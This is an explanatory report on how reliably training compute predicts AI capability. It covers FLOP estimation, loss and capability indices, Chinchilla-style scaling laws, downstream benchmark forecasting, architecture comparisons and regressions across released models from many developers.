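# How reliably training compute predicts AI capability across architectures

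## What are training compute and capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed, but in this report FLOP always means a total. Training the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude takes an enormous number of operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

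More compute has generally produced better models, and a developer knows the compute budget before there is a model to test. Researchers therefore use compute to forecast what a model will be able to do, and several laws impose extra duties above a compute threshold. How good the forecast is depends on how one counts the training operations, how one measures capability, and what one means by "predict", which people tend to leave vague.

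### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, software runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

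The standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which turns the text so far into a prediction, multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, does two such multiply-and-add steps, one for the parameter itself and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. This adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

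Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the same figure.

Because the rule multiplies N by D, different models can have similar training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 9 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

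The 6ND rule leaves out the compute a model uses to compare tokens with one another and to turn its final output into probabilities over the vocabulary. Both shrink relative to the rest as models grow, as the fuller formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows. Differences in how compute is counted matter more. For Llama 3 8B, 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10²³. The same table lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own, but at 5.80 × 10²⁴ when it includes the compute for training and running the larger "teacher" model that helped to train it. Either Gemma figure can be correct, depending on whether the teacher's compute is meant to be included.

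When developers of closed models do not disclose N and D, outsiders have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the usual method, which is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 per cent. For example, OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for an image model called iGPT-L. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30 per cent utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch gives its figures 90 per cent confidence bands, which range from a factor of 3 either way for the best documented to a factor of 31 for the most speculative, including GPT-4. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch sometimes infers compute from test scores. Those estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores, and Epoch advises excluding them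 from any analysis of that relationship.

### From loss to a capability index

The measure closest to the training process is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that its developer held out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens, and lower is better.

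Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, at least under controlled conditions. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when compute (C) is allocated efficiently, loss is proportional to C to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11 per cent. A scaling law is a fitted formula like this one that gives loss or a test score as a function of compute, model size or data.

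Models' losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same held-out text, split into tokens the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a dataset that *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes as fixed, held out and taken from OpenAI's own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using this measure to compare developers. Anthropic then published a curve measured on Anthropic's own code, so the two companies' results can't be compared directly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the same difficulty about tokenizers and training data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead.

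Most users care whether a model can do a task, not what its loss is. Benchmarks measure this with fixed sets of questions or tasks and a score, usually the percentage correct. MMLU has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model. Llama 3 8B gets 69.4 per cent on MMLU when the prompt contains five solved examples and 73.0 per cent when it contains none but the model reasons step by step. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a larger difference for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, or 55.56 per cent if the testers counted its refusals to answer as failures.

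Percentages are also an awkward scale for tracking progress because they compress differences near 0 and 100. Researchers therefore often convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 2.2 and 99 per cent becomes 4.6. Going from 90 to 99 per cent is a slightly larger gain in log-odds than going from 50 to 90, which fits the intuition that removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors is a large improvement. Log-odds often rise in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, while the same data in percentages form an S-shaped curve.

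Any one benchmark is useful only in the middle of that curve. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on a hard mathematics test, and current models all get close to full marks on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method, which rests on one equation:

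score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, the inverse of log-odds. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how fast the score rises from there. Ho and colleagues fitted all the numbers at once to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing, but this is fine as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks to place easy and hard ones on the same scale. The fit does not use compute or release date, so comparing the index with compute later is a fair test.

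The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them for its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results per model. In its data of 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 126, Llama 3.1 405B 129, OpenAI's o3 147 and Claude Fable 5 162. The intervals are fairly wide. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 90 per cent range runs from about 125 to 131.

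An overall capability index summarizes a model much better than any single test. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Some of that agreement reflects large gaps between models, since a 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank the same way on almost any test. Ho and colleagues also found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a test with images. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index.

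Models with the same loss can score very differently on a capability index. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) relays figures from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI in which GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. On Epoch's index, they score 129 and 143. The difference arose in post-training, which is everything done to a model after the main run on text, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) still rates loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after the main run, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. 6ND doesn't either, if D counts only the tokens of the main run.

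### Designs that spend compute differently

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense transformer, the architecture usually used as the baseline for comparisons. A transformer relies on attention, which draws on earlier tokens when processing each token. "Dense" means that the model uses every parameter for every token.

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for any one token. *ÜberWeb* and Epoch use this smaller number, the active parameter count, as N. Meta considered an MoE for Llama 3 but chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable.

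State-space models keep information about the earlier text in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. They update this memory token by token, so each token takes the same amount of compute however long the text gets. Mamba is the best-known example.

Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers. The attention layers can look up an exact earlier passage that the recurrent layers' fixed-size memory may have lost, and the recurrent layers reduce the compute needed to process long texts.

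### Better methods as extra compute

A FLOP count doesn't measure how efficiently a training run used its operations. Researchers measure that efficiency by asking how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one. If the old method needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁴, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 6. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so the new model has 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if its baseline is stated.

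Six happens to be the central estimate of Ho and colleagues for one year of progress. They model capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe, meaning the design, data and training method together. Three generations of Llama models, each with its own recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. On the same raw scale, ten times the compute is then worth about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The estimate is shaky: k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between the generations, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that a better recipe gives the same gain at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

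### What it means to predict

The same formula helps to separate three claims that often pass under one name.

The narrowest prediction is a forecast for a larger run of the same recipe. A developer trains several small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the larger model, as Meta did when choosing the data for Llama 3. Because the recipe, b, stays fixed, the forecast's accuracy depends only on whether the curve keeps its shape.

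Differences between released models are harder to explain, because b varies between developers. *Scaling with Collapse* lists OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 4.67 × 10²³ FLOP and an average of 74.8 per cent over seven benchmarks. Llama 3 8B had twice the compute but averaged 72.0 per cent. According to Epoch AI, scores across different models and data are less predictable from compute but still correlated with it.

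Another claim is that compute limits what a model can do, whoever builds it. This claim concerns the best existing training recipes. It can be expressed as a capability boundary, the score that only the best few per cent of models at a given compute exceed. Lawmakers who set a compute cutoff rely heavily on this claim, since they assume that models below the cutoff are not the dangerous ones.

Each of these can hold while the others fail. If every developer's models fell exactly on a straight line but the lines lay far apart, forecasts within each family would be perfect, but compute would be a poor guide to which of two rival models is better. Across models whose compute spans a factor of a million, compute will probably explain most of the variation in scores because the range is wide, but it may still misrank two models that differ by a factor of two. A boundary can stay stable even when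 mediocre models are scattered widely below it. It can also drift while every family's own line stays straight. If the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold each year, a score that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after.

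## How well does compute predict scores when the recipe is fixed?

Forecasts for a larger run of the same recipe usually predict loss from compute, then benchmark score from loss. The first step works very well. The second works for some benchmarks but fails badly for others, and researchers disagree about how common the failures are.

### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 power law came with advice on how to spend a larger budget. By their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so about 3.2 times each. They tested the advice on a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion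 parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and their formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens, as in 6ND. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since most sentences can continue in more than one way. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself:

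A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.084

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's earlier Gopher took slightly less, but it had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens, and its loss comes out at 1.99. So even within one recipe, predicting loss from compute requires knowing how the developer split that compute between parameters and tokens.

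When compute is split well between parameters and data, the formula reduces to a power law in compute alone, with L − E proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) and an exponent of about −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, E. For Chinchilla, the loss above E would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and the total loss from 1.94 to 1.86, or 4 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor, predicts a fall of 11 per cent.

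The published constants were slightly wrong. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper, found that the published formula fitted them poorly, and refitted it. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The new constants barely change Chinchilla's predicted loss, which rises from 1.94 to 1.97, but they lower the estimate of how much of that loss more compute could remove, from 0.25 to 0.16.

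Two careful groups gave very different advice about model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that traced the disagreement to details that matter mostly for small models, such as whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and how well the researchers tuned each run. The paper's own experiments suggest that tuning matters most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). With 4 random combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best achievable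 loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer that tunes its small runs badly will therefore fit a curve that partly reflects its poor choice of settings.

With good tuning, compute can predict loss closely. Marin, an open project that trains language models, built a set of models called Delphi from a single recipe, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. On the Chinchilla curve, a loss error of that size corresponds to about 10 per cent of the compute, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in most outside estimates of a closed model's compute.

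### Why a smooth loss can give a jagged score

Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.22, but the score rises only from 0.1 to 11 per cent. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the loss falls by just 0.17 more, but the score rises to 60 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the score would see little change for a long time and then what looked like a sudden new ability.

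In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly past some scale. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness often comes from the choice of metric. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces their comparison, in which the jumps disappear when a smooth metric replaces exact match or accuracy. Delphi's benchmark accuracy likewise stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, while the underlying probabilities improve steadily.

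The reply explains many of the jumps, but it is of limited help to forecasters. A person deciding whether a model can write working exploits cares about the thresholded score, because a program with one wrong token often doesn't run. A smooth metric is useful for forecasting that score only if it can be reliably converted into it. Scores on some tasks also still jump when researchers use smoother metrics.

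Multiple-choice tests have a problem of their own. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a score is calculated, for five model families on twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The grader then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice.

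Rescaling causes most of the loss in predictability, because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05, its loss on the right answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which the usual scaling laws don't do.

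Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect question by question on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before rescaling, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log probability of the right answer. After rescaling, only about 40 per cent did, and scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The three measures ranked in much the same order across benchmarks and model families. These correlations are for single questions, and much of the noise cancels in an average over thousands of them, so they leave open how well compute predicts the score on a whole benchmark.

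### How large the errors are

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data, using less than 1 per cent of the two larger models' combined compute. They used the Chinchilla formula to forecast task loss, which measures a model's error on a benchmark's correct answers, and then an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

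On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the true score for both models. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. On ARC-Challenge the forecasts missed by about 17 per cent of the true score. Bhagia and colleagues found that a useful warning sign of such misses is how much a benchmark's loss varies between the last ten saved copies of the largest small model. For the 7-billion-parameter target, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. Forecasts were also less accurate on small benchmarks such as OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions.

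These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy benchmarks out of the main eight, and they took the full answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, where the model picks A, B, C or D, small models guess at random, and models beat chance only once they reach several billion parameters.

Prediction works much less well on a less selective sample of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results on 46 tasks and sorted them by the shape of the curve. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were too noisy to use, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Small changes in set-up also affected how predictable the scores were. CommonsenseQA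 scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean law in another's, although both used the same validation text and nominally the same task.

To reach the 39 per cent figure, Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clean S-curve could count as unpredictable. A trend can also be missing because of the models tested rather than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend emerged among models with a wider range. The figure is best taken as a warning against assuming that an arbitrary benchmark will be predictable, and it is weak evidence of how predictable a well-chosen one can be.

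Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the loss altogether and predict accuracy straight from compute. At Apple they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fit

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This simple formula produces an S-curve. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln(Q), and a score of 10 per cent goes to 32, then 56, 75 and 87 per cent with each further tenfold increase.

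Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on larger ones. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. When they compared the direct formula with two versions of the two-step method, its average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-step versions. They think the two-step method is less accurate because converting the forecast loss to accuracy amplifies any error in it.

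Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens, their average error was over 30 points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups tackled very different problems. Krajewski and colleagues' largest test run had 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues' targets had roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they warn that the fits are brittle below a threshold that differs by task. So the evidence for the direct formula covers short extrapolations on benchmarks where the small models have already started to improve. This is more useful to a developer than to anyone worried about an ability that no small model has yet.

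In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues address that case by making a benchmark easier by adjustable amounts until even weak models score above zero. One way is to put the first part of a worked solution into the prompt. Another is to mix the small model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that has been given the solution. More help affects scores in roughly the same way as more compute, so they fit one S-curve to both compute and help, then use it to forecast how a large model would score without help.

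The hinted forecast was tested on Delphi, where models below 10²² FLOP solve at most about 2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the 10²³ FLOP model solves 25.9 per cent. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousand times less than the target, the forecast came within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points, and by 12 when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP. Across Delphi and four families of released models, on GSM8K and two harder tests, the median error was 21 points for the ordinary curve and 4.3 for the hinted forecast.

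This is the best evidence so far that some apparent jumps are predictable in advance, but the method takes a lot of care. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained several copies of each small Delphi model from different random starting points. Without the extra copies, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to get for tasks that no model or person can yet do. Delphi was also the only one of the five families that its developer had built as a ladder on one data recipe. The forecasts for the other four used parameter counts in place of compute.

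*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast scores from the histories of publicly available models, instead of choosing a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-curve, and it also worked on architectures not in its training data. But it needs early accuracy scores from the run it is forecasting, so a developer can use it to estimate how a current run will probably end, but a regulator can't use it to predict what a planned run will produce.

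### Does architecture change the link between loss and ability?

All the studies so far kept the architecture fixed, and nearly all used dense transformers. Krajewski and colleagues say they did not test mixture-of-experts models. If a new architecture reached a given loss with half the compute, it would also reach the matching abilities with half the compute only if that loss corresponded to the same abilities in both architectures.

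Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a version of this with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba state-space models from scratch, at about 420 million parameters, and added released models from other groups. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers of benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Copies of one model from different points in training fall along a curve. The researchers then changed one ingredient, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

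Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect. Replacing the transformer with Mamba barely moved the curve, and the same was true of changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once or the optimizer settings.

In their point-by-point comparison, the average loss on benchmark answers after about 8 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, was 4.75 for Mamba and 4.78 for the transformer. On FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, it was 3.88 and 4.04. Switching datasets therefore changed the loss by at least 0.7, compared with at most 0.16 for switching architectures. The 0.16 gap is still notable because the two FineWeb-Edu models had the same loss, 2.90, on held-out FineWeb-Edu text.

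*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for models of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some models trained on the same data several times and others trained on paraphrases. On each benchmark, the same curve related loss to score under both strategies.

If this holds in general, researchers could train two architectures on the same data, compare how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, and assume the same ratio applies to reaching a given level of ability. Loss is easy to measure and has little noise, so they could use small experiments to answer questions that otherwise require large ones. Lourie and colleagues rely on this assumption in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, and describe it as models with the same loss having the same capabilities.

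That is a stronger claim than Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. They measured loss on correct answers, but accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, the Mamba models they plotted never scored above chance, although their loss followed the curve closely, so that benchmark can't show whether two architectures would answer the same questions correctly. The models they trained themselves were about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B and processed at most about 3,000 tokens at a time. Some differences between architectures appear mainly in longer texts or narrow skills, and state-space models can be worse than transformers at recalling an earlier passage even when their average loss is equal. The comparison also didn't cover post-training, where GPT-4o and o1 diverged despite having the same loss.

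Two architectures that share a curve could still need different amounts of compute to reach the same point on it, because the curve relates one loss to another, not loss to compute.

The large effect of data matters more when comparing models from different companies, because each company uses its own data and mostly keeps it secret. Models with equal loss on the same text can then differ in ability, and equal compute is an even weaker sign of equal ability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared base models (models before post-training) from many families. They found that a model with more training compute often scored lower than one with less.

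## How much of the difference between released models does compute explain?

Large gaps in benchmark scores between models with similar training compute are easy to find. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists BLOOM, an open model from 2022, at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and 31 per cent on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, from 2024, used slightly less compute and scores 69 per cent. Falcon-180B used eleven times as much as the Qwen model and scores 70 per cent. Pairs in which the model with more compute scores much higher are just as easy to find. Llama 2 70B, which used ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B, scores 70 per cent, while the smaller model scores 44. Because individual pairs can support either conclusion, researchers have fitted statistical models to dozens or hundreds of released models at once and tried to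 separate the effect of compute from everything else that differs between developers.

### One line per family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. No single benchmark can distinguish between models over such a wide range. On MMLU, for instance, the smallest and largest Pythia models both score about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, although the largest was trained with about 170 times as much compute.

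They therefore combined the benchmarks using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so it works as a measure of overall capability.

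Within each family, this measure rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families. The lines fit well, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9. But many families have only three to five models, often trained on the same number of tokens, and almost anything that improves with size will give a high R² on so few points.

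Ruan and colleagues use the lines to express any model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On MMLU alone, for example, Qwen1.5-14B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 2.5 times as much as Qwen1.5-14B. BLOOM scores below Llama 2 7B, which took less than a quarter of BLOOM's compute.

Ruan and colleagues also used their capability measures to forecast scores on harder tasks. For most tasks, they fitted curves to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested the curves on the 30 larger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Curves based on the capability measures forecast the larger models' scores accurately, while curves based on FLOP did much worse. On two benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks, the researchers could forecast GPT-4's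 scores from those of weaker models. They also registered forecasts in May 2024, which held up reasonably well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

These successes are weak evidence for compute as a predictor, because the forecasts start from a model's scores on other benchmarks, which are available only once the model exists. Predicting capability from a planned amount of compute still requires a line fitted to models from the same family. Training FLOP alone gave reasonable forecasts on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, possibly because averaging over many tasks reduces noise. But those forecasts failed for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text.

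Fitting a line takes several models, and a developer planning its next one may have only a small model to go on. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by assuming that extra resources help every family equally and that families differ only in their starting level. One small model is then enough to place a family's line. They also replace overall capability with a few skills, each of which follows

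skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

where α is the family's starting level, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. Because N and D enter separately, two models from one family with equal compute can have different skills.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this model to 30 families and 12 benchmarks. To test it, they hid all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Their errors were often lower than those of methods that use only FLOP. On some benchmarks, a version with the same starting level for every family did nearly as well, so differences between families matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

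When the fit used three skills, the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of tokens. Knowledge depended strongly on both, and seemed to depend less on the model family than the other skills did. Instruction following changed far more with instruction tuning than with size or tokens, so compute is a poor guide to it. These labels are interpretations, and the third no longer makes sense if the fit uses four skills. The method also can't predict the skills of a new developer's first model, because there is no earlier model from which to estimate α.

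### Separating compute from the developer

Neither group estimated what share of the differences between models is due to compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this regression:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

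The left side is the log-odds of the score, after adjusting the score so that guessing counts as zero. The period term captures field-wide progress, using three periods of nine months to a year. The developer term captures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models trained with the same compute. The residual is the part of each model's result that the other terms don't explain.

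Compute, period and developer together account for 53 per cent of the variation in log-odds (R² = 0.526). These factors overlap; large companies, for instance, tend to use more compute. To divide the variation among them, Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages the rise in R² when each one enters. Compute accounts for 32 per cent of the total variation, developer for 14 and period for about 7, which leaves 47 per cent unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute accounts for 45 per cent and 36 per cent remains unexplained.

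The slope β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a model from 50 per cent to 69 per cent, or from 20 per cent to 36 per cent. The standard error is 0.19, so the true slope could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.2.

Dividing any other term by the slope converts it into compute. At equal compute and for the same developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.692 log-odds higher than those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Since ten times the compute is worth 0.789:

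0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877, and 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

Shared progress was therefore worth about 7.5 times the compute. This estimate is uncertain. The term for the middle period is 0.702, which would mean, implausibly, that the field made no progress between the middle and last periods. Among major developers, the last period's term is only 0.307, equivalent to 2.2 times the compute. With a standard error of 0.230, that term is not clearly different from zero.

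The same conversion puts DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at about 60 times. Part of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from how compute is counted, because the FLOP counts for its Phi models leave out the compute that other models used to generate their training text. The Phi models also stood out in Ruan and colleagues' data. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are so wide that the data are compatible with no advantage over small developers.

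Models from the same developer also vary widely in compute efficiency. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. In log-odds, that is a gap of about 1.27, roughly the difference between scoring 35 and 65 per cent. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the efficiency gap is 186-fold.

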